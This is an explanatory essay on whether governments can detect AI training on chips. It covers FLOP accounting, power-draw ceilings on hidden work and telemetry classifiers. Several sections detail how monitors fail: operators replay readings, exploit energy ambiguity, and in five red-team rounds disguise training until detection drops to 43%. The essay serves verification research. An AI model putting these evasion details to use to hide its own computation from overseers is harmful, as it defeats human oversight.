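# Can Governments Tell What Computation Is Running? Evidence and Consequences for Intervening in AI Development

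## The question, and what a regulator would have to observe

Compute monitoring means watching the hardware that artificial intelligence runs on to learn what its owners are doing with it. It matters to AI policy because the stronger proposals for governing AI development, from reporting duties to an international pause, assume that a government can tell when someone trains a large model. A government can enforce such rules only to the extent that someone can detect violations. Whether anyone can do so, with what instruments and with how many mistakes, is an empirical question, and researchers published much of the direct evidence only in 2026.

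The question has also become more pressing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP, which wants Washington to prepare verification measures in its talks with China. In early October, more than two dozen researchers proposed stopping the training of new frontier models for about ten years while keeping existing models in service. Two of them explained the plan to the magazine Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the same group concede that nobody may be able to detect a small training job on a single computer. They are confident that larger violations could be caught, because going well beyond current models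 would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the violator would have to persuade the world that those chips were only serving customers. The plan would eventually replace today's chips with ones that cannot practically train new frontier models, but until then somebody would have to distinguish training from serving customers on the existing chips.

States that cannot tell what computation is running have poor alternatives. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists two: give rivals full visibility into every job, or switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm it. Switching off the chips also ends the income from running existing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that cannot check its rival may refuse any limit, since one-sided restraint could leave it behind.

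Shavit (2023) gave the idea a detailed technical form in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed that chips keep logs for inspectors to check later. He built on Hwang's early work on computing power and the social effects of machine learning, and on Baker's lessons from nuclear arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues then developed the idea into six largely independent layers of verification, and in 2026 several groups began testing parts of it on real chips.

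### Chips, models and operations

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic used in AI, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. A cluster is a group of accelerators connected by links fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Shavit uses the speed of these links to distinguish data-centre chips from gaming cards, which exchange data with their neighbours more slowly. A workload is the job a chip or cluster is running at a given time.

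A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. Training is computation that changes those numbers. To train a language model, the developer feeds in text, split into word fragments called tokens, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. The first training run, usually the largest, is called pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training, sometimes a small job, that adapts an existing model to a task or style of answering. Inference is using a model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply, without changing its weights.

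The size of a computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second in a number format common in AI, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

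### One training step

Training repeats a single cycle thousands or millions of times. The cycle begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model layer by layer to produce predictions. The program compares these with the actual text to get a single measure of error. In the backward pass, the program works back through the layers from that error and computes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient.

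Large runs usually train many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different share of the batch, so each copy ends up with a different gradient. The chips therefore exchange their gradients and average them. In the next step, called the optimizer update, the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, typically also using running averages of earlier gradients that it keeps in memory. It then moves on to the next batch.

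Inference consists only of forward passes, with no backward pass or optimizer update, so the chips have no gradients to exchange. It needs far less communication than training, but the presence of network traffic is still a poor sign of training, because when a model is too big for one chip, the chips serving it must pass intermediate results to each other.

These differences leave physical traces. During the optimizer update, a chip spends its time reading and rewriting weights. Memory speed limits this work, so the chip draws less power than during the forward and backward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this phase distinguishes training most clearly in a GPU's power draw. A large run also synchronizes its chips, so the repeating cycle can be visible in the electricity supply of a whole site. Kimpson,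 Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector based on this pattern. The forward pass is much less informative because training and inference share it. An observer therefore has to record at least one full cycle, and Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that each five-second recording of training contained a complete optimizer update.

### Counting the operations

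Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2ND operations. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size for every one in the forward pass, one to find the gradient for the weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. That adds 4ND. So:

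- training takes about 6ND FLOP;
- inference takes about 2ND FLOP.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the derivation, and EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same split. Both rules leave out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in its context. For a typical design, the ratio of attention computation to the rest is the length of the text in tokens divided by eight times the model's width, so for a width of about 8,000 the two are equal at around 64,000 tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, N must count only the parameters that a token uses.

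Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is somewhat below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Running the finished model once over the same text takes a third as much computation, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A regulator can also estimate the same figure from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the job achieves. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in one of its own examples, the 70-billion-parameter run would occupy 10,000 A100s for just under seven weeks. A cluster that large would be hard to hide,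 but even an exact total does not show what kind of work the chips did. The same 10,000 chips would be just as busy for just as long if they served 45 trillion tokens to users, because 2ND then also comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴.

The computation that hardware performs also differs from the computation that the law counts. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again in the backward pass. The European Commission leaves this repeated work out of the total, but a power meter would register it because every operation a chip executes uses energy. When a developer has one model write non-public training text for another, the hardware is running inference, but the Commission counts that computation towards the second model's training, including the computation used for discarded drafts.

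### Where, how much, what kind, and what exactly

"What are they running?" is really four questions, and proposals for monitoring often slide from one to another.

1. **Location.** Where are the accelerators, and how many are there? A limit on the number of chips that anyone may own needs nothing further. The hard part is showing that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many small sites.
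2. **Quantity.** How many operations did the chips perform over a given period? Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, confine themselves to this question and set aside what type of work the operations belonged to.
3. **Class.** Was the work training, inference or something other than AI, such as a climate simulation? Deciding this from indirect signals is workload classification. A pause on training that lets inference continue depends on it for as long as chips capable of both remain in use.
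4. **Content.** Which program ran, on which data, and which model came out? A rule that permits narrow scientific models and forbids general ones needs an answer here, as does any rule about dangerous training data.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. To apply one, a regulator must know the quantity of computation and also its class, since only some operations count. The regulator may also need to know something about its content, because the threshold applies to the accumulated training of one model. An observer who sees two medium-sized runs in two buildings must find out whether the second continued from the weights of the first.

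The list runs roughly from easy to hard, because each item requires more detail about the job. But if the operator cheats, a power meter may be better at identifying the class of computation than at measuring its quantity. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone constrain the amount of computation only weakly, yet Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, flagged nearly all of the training he ran on a monitored GPU, including disguised training.

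A regulator cannot tell the content of a computation from the hardware it uses. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Power meters and bandwidth monitors added to existing machines don't solve the problem, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* finds that they cannot attest to internal information about the computation. An operator could prove what it is running by opening everything to inspection, but that would expose its trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that governments are more likely to adopt methods that keep law-abiding operators' work private, which is one reason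 so much of the research tries to identify only the class of a computation.

Operators will often volunteer a lot of information, so Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that an operator's declared work is what the operator says it is, and checking that no large undeclared work is running alongside it or elsewhere. They limit both checks to jobs that use thousands of chips for several months.

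### Who is watching whom

How much an observer can learn depends heavily on who controls the machine. The operator is the party under observation, and the verifier is the party that wants to know what computation is running.

A cloud provider is in the easiest position to monitor a tenant because it owns the building, the chips and the network, while the tenant rents time and chooses the program, the data and the model. Billing records alone give the provider a fair idea of where computation is running and how much, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists them, with other provider metadata, first in its catalogue of monitoring mechanisms. The provider can trust its own instruments, but a government that relies on them must also trust the provider. The arrangement fails when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer is then both provider and tenant.

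When a state monitors a firm in its territory, the firm may control both the hardware and the software, and the state controls neither. But the state can legally require the firm to keep records and punish false ones, and employees who know of a violation may come forward. Telemetry, the readings a chip produces about its own operation, reaches the state through the firm's own software, so its value depends partly on the firm's fear of getting caught.

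A state verifying another state's computation lacks even that support. The operator controls the chips, the software and the site, can put pressure on staff who might talk, and may have help from government hackers. The verifier has its own intelligence services and whatever access an agreement grants. There are precedents for such access, such as the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for assurance about American ones. Telemetry, however, is nearly worthless here unless something protects it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp explain that software under the operator's control can report made-up figures, or replay the readings of a permitted job while a different one runs. This is why there is interest in instruments that belong to the verifier. In the setting that Kimpson and colleagues analyse, the operator chooses the workload,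 the numbers it multiplies, their format, the clock speed and the idle states, and the verifier can trust only a meter on the power feed.

We need further evidence before applying results from one of these settings to another. A classifier that works well on a cloud where no one falsifies the readings and tenants hide nothing may fail against a government that has had months to work out how to disguise its computation.

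### Two kinds of error

Two rates describe how well a test for forbidden work performs. The detection rate is the share of forbidden workloads it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted workloads it flags. Neither means much alone, since a test that flags every workload has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. In most tests, the verifier can catch more forbidden work only by flagging more permitted work too.

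In tests on simulated data-centre power, with an operator who made no attempt to hide, the site-level detector of Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a verifier applied a test with those rates to 1,000 jobs, ten of which were forbidden training. The test would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about ten of the 990 permitted ones, so roughly half of its alarms would be false. If only one job in 1,000 were forbidden, false alarms would outnumber true ones by about ten to one. That may be acceptable to a regulator who can follow up an alarm with a phone call, but probably not to a state about to accuse a nuclear-armed rival of breaking a treaty.

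As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that quantified false alarms for detecting training from power. The unit also matters, because a false-alarm rate per job is very different from one per few seconds of recording or per day of monitoring. Kimpson reports one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on the GPU he monitored. One alarm is weak evidence for a rate. But if that rate held for every chip in a cluster of 10,000, each with its own monitor, the verifier would receive more than a thousand false alarms an hour and would have to pool readings from many chips before acting on any alarm.

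## What theory says can be inferred from outside a machine

The most general limit on monitoring comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property concerns what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever stops, rather than how its text looks, such as whether it contains a certain instruction. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Produces a language model of a certain quality" meets both conditions, so no regulator can have software that correctly reports, for every program, whether that program would produce such a model.

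No software can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will train a language model. A regulator with such software could also determine whether any program X ever stops. The regulator would write a new program that first runs X and then, once X has stopped, trains a language model. The new program produces a model only if X stops, so the software's result would also show whether X stops. Determining this for every program is the halting problem, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can solve it.

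Rice's theorem is less damaging to compute monitoring than it sounds. It rules out a procedure that is right about every program, including programs written to defeat it. A procedure can still be right about most programs, or err only on the side of caution, for instance by rejecting all code it cannot analyse. The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited time to run. An inspector who has the code and wants to know what it does in its first 100 days on a particular machine can run it for 100 days and observe what it does.

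More importantly, a regulator does not need to prove what arbitrary code does to learn whether an existing data centre has just carried out something like 10²⁵ operations of training. Those operations take chips, time and electricity however the code is written. A test based on this resource use is statistical, with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and it can be reliable enough to act on without being infallible. The theorem does count against plans to approve code by automatic inspection before it runs, because any inspection software will misjudge some programs or fail to resolve them.

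### Computing on encrypted data

An operator might use encryption to keep the content of a job secret. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but the processor has to decrypt the data before working on it (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*). Fully homomorphic encryption removes that step. The data's owner encrypts it and keeps the key, the machine computes on the encrypted data, and the result is also encrypted.

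Such a scheme hides the data but not the kind of computation being run. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a server answers a prompt that its operator cannot read. The prompt and everything the model computes from it stay secret, but the operator can see the model's architecture and weights, the length of the text and the running time. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to fine-tuning. The server computes the changes to the weights in encrypted form, so its operator cannot read what the model has learned. Because the operator still knows which procedure the server is running in both systems, a cloud provider could not read the data, or perhaps the finished model, but would know that a tenant was fine-tuning a language model, and for how long.

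Computing on encrypted data is far slower than computing on unencrypted data. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 128 encrypted tokens in 156.7 seconds on one A100. By the 2ND rule, the same forward pass without encryption takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, which an A100 at half its peak speed finishes in 13 milliseconds. Encryption therefore makes the job about 12,000 times slower. This fits the range of thousands to tens of thousands given by IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. Energy use may increase even more. Damie, Pop and Posthuma (2025), in *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, measured an increase of about 100,000 times for neural-network inference, although they used small models on an ordinary processor.

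Encrypted training is harder than encrypted inference, and *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) describes it as largely unexplored for deep networks. Zhang and colleagues needed 650.6 seconds on an H200, a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU, to process one batch of 16 short texts with a two-layer model. They trained only a few small matrices added to the model and left its original weights frozen. At a 10,000-fold slowdown, the training run that takes 10,000 A100s just under seven weeks would take the same chips about 1,300 years.

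Encrypted computation is getting faster. The Llama pass took 94.5 seconds in tests by You and colleagues on an H100, the generation after the A100. That is about a quarter of the 366.4 seconds that Fan and colleagues reported for the same model and text length. Intel has also demonstrated a specialized chip, Heracles, which it claims performs encrypted arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor, according to Tom's Hardware. But server processors are slow at AI work, and the claim covers individual mathematical operations rather than a whole training run. For now, encrypting a large run this way would make it far more conspicuous to anyone counting chips or measuring electricity use.

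### Why one power reading fits many workloads

A power meter works whether or not the data are readable, and it is natural to hope that the verifier could simply convert energy into operations. Kimpson and colleagues, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how far that is possible when the operator is trying to cheat. They start from a simple equation for the power a chip draws:

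P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation uses. P₀ is the overhead, which is the power that goes to cooling, leakage current and other uses besides computation.

The energy per operation, r, depends on what the chip is doing, so the verifier cannot simply subtract the overhead, divide by r and add up the operations, as it could if r and P₀ were known constants. Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 multiply matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory placement. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 19.5, about 25 times as much. Most of the spread came from the number format, which changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, because arithmetic on 32-bit numbers uses far more circuitry than arithmetic on 8-bit integers. The data values changed it by a factor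 of nearly two, since multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. Memory placement changed it by only 4% in these calculations, though it would probably matter more in jobs that spend their time moving data. The chip's supply voltage adds perhaps another factor of 1.5, an estimate from device physics, because the computing centre did not let the researchers fix the clock speed, to which the voltage is tied.

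So a chip drawing 100 watts above its overhead might be performing 100 trillion operations per second at one picojoule each, or 50 trillion at two picojoules each. A better meter would not resolve this ambiguity, because the analysis already assumes a perfect one. Measuring for longer would not resolve it either, though it would average out random measurement noise.

### A ceiling on hidden work

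Kimpson and colleagues derive a formula for the limits of this ambiguity. The operator declares how much work the machine did over some period, and the verifier reads the total energy the machine used. The formula then gives how much extra work the machine could have done without that total looking suspicious. The derivation assumes that the declared work really ran, which the verifier would have to establish by other means.

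The verifier has no grounds for an alarm as long as honest work could explain the total energy used. It must therefore accept any total up to the highest plausible energy for the declared operations plus the highest plausible overhead. If the declared operations and overhead actually used the lowest plausible energy, the difference between the two totals is energy that the verifier cannot account for. Dividing that difference by the lowest plausible energy per hidden operation gives the maximum number of hidden operations it could power.

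Hidden operations also need time on the machine, and declared work has taken some of that time already. The ceiling is whichever limit is lower:

β = the smaller of [ h × (a − b) / c + s ] and [ (1 − h) × g ]

- β is the most hidden work the reading cannot exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity. Capacity means the number of operations the machine could perform over the period at full speed, in the number format of the declared work.
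- h is the declared work as a share of that capacity.
- a and b are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation.
- c is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.
- s is the slack from overhead: the gap between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy, divided by c and by the capacity.
- g is the top speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared work's format.

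Suppose a machine could perform 100 operations in the period and its operator declares 50, so h is 0.5. An honest operation uses between 1.0 and 1.6 units of energy, and a hidden one uses 1.0. The overhead leaves no slack, and both kinds of work run at the same speed. The 50 declared operations could honestly have used 80 units. If they used only 50, the other 30 units could power 30 hidden operations. The machine has capacity for 50 hidden operations, so energy is the tighter limit and β is 0.30.

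As the operator declares more work, the energy slack grows but the machine's unused capacity shrinks. At 80% declared use, the slack could cover hidden work equal to 48% of capacity, but only 20% is free. The most work can be hidden when the two limits are equal, which for this machine happens at 62.5% declared use, with 37.5% of capacity hidden. A verifier has to plan for that case because the operator decides how busy the machine is.

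### Measured values for the A100

For a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues put the worst case at 1.16, meaning that the power reading could not rule out 1.16 times as much hidden work as the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. This figure already assumes that someone has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden work that used the least energy, on 8-bit integers, took 0.51 picojoules per operation. The chip's idle power also varied with what it had just been doing, which left 41.2 watts of uncertainty in the overhead.

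The result can exceed one because an A100's published top speed for 8-bit integers is twice its speed for 16-bit numbers. In the worst case, declared work takes 42% of the time, and hidden 8-bit work in the other 58% could reach 1.16 times the 16-bit capacity. At the speeds the researchers' own test programs reached, the worst case would be 0.91. It would be 0.66 if the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, which the researchers consider realistic for anyone secretly training a frontier model.

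Such a ceiling can be too high, since it combines three extremes that may never occur in the same run. A real case of cheating, run on a second A100 to address this, passed the energy test with hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity. For a verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format, the true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Anywhere in that range, power readings alone would be of little use for enforcing a cap on computation.

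The ceiling falls if the verifier knows or assumes more. Each row of this table includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Ceiling on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured examples of useful AI computation | 0.071 |
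| The chip was warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

The verifier can re-run the declared work on its own hardware to estimate how much energy the work should have used, which almost closes the gap between a and b. Some gap remains because no two machines are identical. The 0.34 assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, and energy use on three further A100s agreed to within 2–3%. If the verifier had to use another manufacturer's chips, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the ceiling would be about 0.54. The verifier must also know the clock speed at which the operator ran the work. Without it, re-running hardly helps and the ceiling stays near 1. They suggest three ways to get it: signed readings from the chip, a rule that locks the clock, or an antenna that picks up the chip's emissions. None of these is ready for use, so no verifier can yet take the most valuable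 step in the table.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the cheater is doing useful computation. The operations that use the least energy on the chip multiply zeros and compute nothing useful, so a ceiling based on them is too high. Kimpson and colleagues measured one layer of a trained language model on real text, in two configurations, and found that an operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times the lowest figure. The correction is sensible, but two examples cannot establish a minimum for all useful computation. An operator whose program used less energy per operation could do more computation than the table indicates. The final row is easier to accept because a chip that works throughout the period cannot have the overhead of a cold one. Ruling that out narrows the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts.

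These numbers come from single chips of one model, with energy readings from the chip's built-in counter. A meter on the power feed would also pick up losses in power conversion and cooling, which would raise the ceiling. An operator might also raise it by varying the clock speed, which the experiments could not test. A verifier could probably lower it by studying how power changed from moment to moment, since the analysis uses only total energy. The formula does not yet cover a whole data centre, where the operator could also choose how to spread declared work across chips.

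Even the most favourable figure, 0.059, would allow a lot of hidden computation in a large cluster. If it held for each of 100,000 A100s, the hidden share would equal the output of 5,900 chips at full speed. That is enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model of the earlier example, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in about 40 days.

### Amount and kind

The amount of computation and its kind show up in different features of the same power recording. A verifier estimates the amount from the total energy, which is hard to interpret because r is uncertain. Even a perfect count of operations would not show what kind of computation ran. Evidence of the kind comes from the pattern of power over time, such as the dip at each optimizer update. If every operation in a training run used twice as much energy, a verifier relying on the meter might overestimate the number of operations by a factor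 of two, but the dips would still arrive at the same intervals.

A high ceiling on hidden work is therefore not evidence that a verifier cannot recognise training, though recognising it may still be hard. An operator who could change r freely from moment to moment could flatten the dips or imitate some other pattern. Real chips are less flexible, because their power can change only so fast and the hardware partly controls its own clock speed. Experiments are needed to measure how much disguise is still possible and how much it would slow the operator's work.

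## Experiments that read the chip's own counters

A data-centre GPU already measures itself. Sensors and counters on the chip track its condition, and software on the host computer can read them through a library that Nvidia supplies. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested how well nine of these readings reveal training. The nine are:

- how busy the processor is, and how busy its memory is;
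- how much memory the job occupies;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the rates at which data enter and leave the chip over its link to the host.

They read all nine once a second, which did not measurably slow the job.

The readings can reveal the class of a workload because training produces a regular rhythm and uses memory for gradients and running averages, which inference does not need. The load in inference often rises and falls with incoming requests. But the readings contain no code, text or weights. Two developers who train the same model design on different data should produce almost the same telemetry, so the method protects their secrets but cannot be used to check content. Memory use does give some indication of the model's size.

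### Miners and research clusters

Security researchers had already used counters to catch covert cryptocurrency mining, in which malware earns money for someone else on a victim's computer. Mining runs one algorithm over and over, which raises some of the processor's event counts more than others. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second while two laptops mined eleven currencies or did eleven ordinary tasks, such as video calls and games. Their classifiers told mining from other work with at least 99% accuracy, and five seconds of readings were enough. However, a profile learned on one processor model did not work on another. Gangwal and colleagues also assumed that a miner would want full profit and so would not use computation to hide. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining*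 (2025) notes that such methods need administrator rights and that miners can change their behaviour to distort the readings.

In 2022, Tang and colleagues set a public challenge to classify AI jobs on the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster whose users mostly had no reason to hide anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that classifiers trained on similar data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test that June.

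### From readings to a verdict

They made about 1,400 recordings on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 captured training, which was disguised in 421 cases. Another 352 captured inference, and the remaining 185 covered scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining, idle chips and other non-AI cases. The recordings total 65 hours, an average of under three minutes each.

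Software cuts each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and computes 166 features from each. Most are plain statistics, such as the average and spread of each reading. Others measure rhythm, such as how closely the power draw matches its level a few seconds earlier, or how strongly it repeats at a fixed interval.

A random forest then uses the features to estimate the probability that the job is training. The forest is a collection of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. To build a tree, the algorithm looks for the questions that best separate labelled examples of training from everything else. A single tree tends to fit accidents in its examples, so the forest combines the answers of 400 trees. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the examples, and each question can use only a few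 randomly chosen features. The verifier chooses how high the estimated probability must be to raise an alarm. A regulator looking for covert training might set a lower threshold than a cloud provider that does not want to bother honest customers.

The version meant for deployment uses two forests. The first classifies jobs as AI or not, and the second classifies AI jobs as training or not. The second forest receives no absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed, only the shapes and rhythms of the readings, which keeps it from learning traits specific to particular chips.

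A single snapshot of the chip would not be enough to distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari compared jobs by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 configurations that did no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Some of these were language models processing a long prompt, which uses the processor in much the same way as a forward pass in training.

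They also argue that energy use distinguishes training from inference, since training needs three times as much computation per token. But telemetry does not show how many tokens the chip processed, so the classifier has to rely mostly on how the telemetry changes over time.

### Accuracy and transfer to new chips

Across all runs, including the disguised ones, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. The tests kept all windows from a run together, so the forest was never tested on a run it had partly trained on. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. Logistic regression, a simpler method, reached only 89.8%, which suggests that much of the evidence lies in combinations of features.

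The classifier also transferred to new hardware, where the mining detector had failed. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine and above 99% on the B200. Variety in the training data seems to matter, since a classifier trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. But many of the same programs had presumably run on the other eight models too, so this is a better test of unfamiliar chips than of unfamiliar software. The forest's accuracy on undisguised programs it had never seen was 97.6%.

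The 3.06% false-alarm rate is probably the better guide to a real data centre, but it may be too low. The collection had no inference services with many simultaneous users and no data-preparation pipelines, both of which are common in commercial data centres. If some of those jobs resemble training, the false-alarm rate will be higher.

### Five rounds of disguise and response

The researchers tested evasion over five rounds, acting as both attacker and defender. In each round, they wrote new ways to disguise training, aimed at the current classifier's weak points, and then retrained the classifier on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise. In the fifth round, the attacker could inspect the classifier itself, which they compare to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software.

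| Round | Detected by the previous round's classifier | Detected after retraining on other disguises only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, attacker has the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The last column shows the harder case, where it had trained on other disguises but not the one being tested. The detection rate in that case averaged 95.2% over the 18 families that needed no inside knowledge, and 92.2% when the two families from the fifth round were included.

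The worst cases matter more than the average because an operator with something to hide would not choose a disguise at random. Five of the 20 families fell below 90%. The attacker needed access to the classifier to reach the lowest rate, 43%, but not the next lowest, 59%, which came from the first round.

The last column also somewhat overstates the verifier's performance, because the classifier had learned from other disguises in the same round, which often shared ideas with the one under test. A verifier facing a new kind of disguise would perform closer to the middle column. In round 3, the existing classifier caught only about half of the disguised training, and its performance recovered after it had learned from related examples. A new disguise may therefore work until the verifier obtains an example of it, as with computer viruses. A verifier that stores its telemetry could at least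 run an improved classifier over the old recordings.

Training on several GPUs at once was much harder to hide. On machines with up to eight GPUs, the retrained classifier detected each of the four families of disguise for such jobs at least 99.6% of the time. Chips that train together must keep exchanging data, which gives the classifier more evidence that the operator has to conceal. This result is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands of chips, but no training job in the experiment ran on more than one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on large clusters to be just as easy to detect, which is plausible but untested.

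Disguise can also raise power use outside the GPU, which the GPU's own counters do not register. On a desktop machine with a meter at the wall socket, four families of disguise raised this power use to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs. The researchers call disguise uneconomic at frontier scale but do not report how much each disguise slowed training. They also wrote every disguise in PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, so an operator able to write its own low-level GPU code might disguise its work better or with less overhead.

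### One correct flag in four

Suppose a verifier applies the test once to 100,000 GPUs. On 1,000 of them someone is training illicitly, and the other 99,000 are serving customers or doing work unrelated to AI. At the measured rates:

- the test flags 989 of the 1,000 illicit GPUs and misses 11;
- it also flags 3.06% of the 99,000 innocent ones, or about 3,030.

That makes about 4,020 flags, of which 989, or roughly one in four, are correct. Rahman and Tajdari report that more than 97% of flags were correct in their own data, but about 62% of their runs were training, compared with 1% of the GPUs here.

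The verifier can check a flagged GPU again in later windows. If errors were independent from one window to the next, an innocent GPU would have a 0.0306³ chance, or about 1 in 35,000, of being flagged three times in a row. A verifier that acted only on three consecutive flags would then accuse about three innocent GPUs in the whole fleet and still catch 967 of the 1,000 illicit ones, so almost every accusation would be right.

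Repeated readings help this much only if the errors are independent. A false alarm caused by a passing fluctuation will probably disappear in the next window, but one caused by a permitted program that uses the chip in the same way as training will come back for as long as the program runs. In the extreme case, where 3.06% of the GPUs that aren't used for training run programs that always look like training, a thousand readings leave the verifier with the same 3,030 false accusations as one reading. Training can also go undetected repeatedly, since a disguise that works in one window may work in all of them. Combining readings from many chips has the same weakness when all of them run the same program. The experiment does not report how far errors repeat within a job, so its results can't yet be used to calculate how much repetition would help.

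Repeated testing produces more false alarms if the verifier raises an alarm at every flag. A day contains 2,880 separate half-minute windows, so a 3.06% false-alarm rate would mean about 88 false alarms per innocent GPU per day. If the classifier keeps getting a program wrong, the practical remedy is for the verifier to ask the operator what the program is, check the answer by some other means, and add the program to the classifier's examples.

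### The price of more detailed counters

GPUs can report far more than nine numbers a second. Profiling tools, which programmers use to find out why code is slow, count events separately for each small program, or kernel, that the chip executes. WAVE, a 2026 system for overseeing AI models, reads 24 of these event counters. This would slow a commercial cluster too much to be usable because, according to Rahman and Tajdari, it makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

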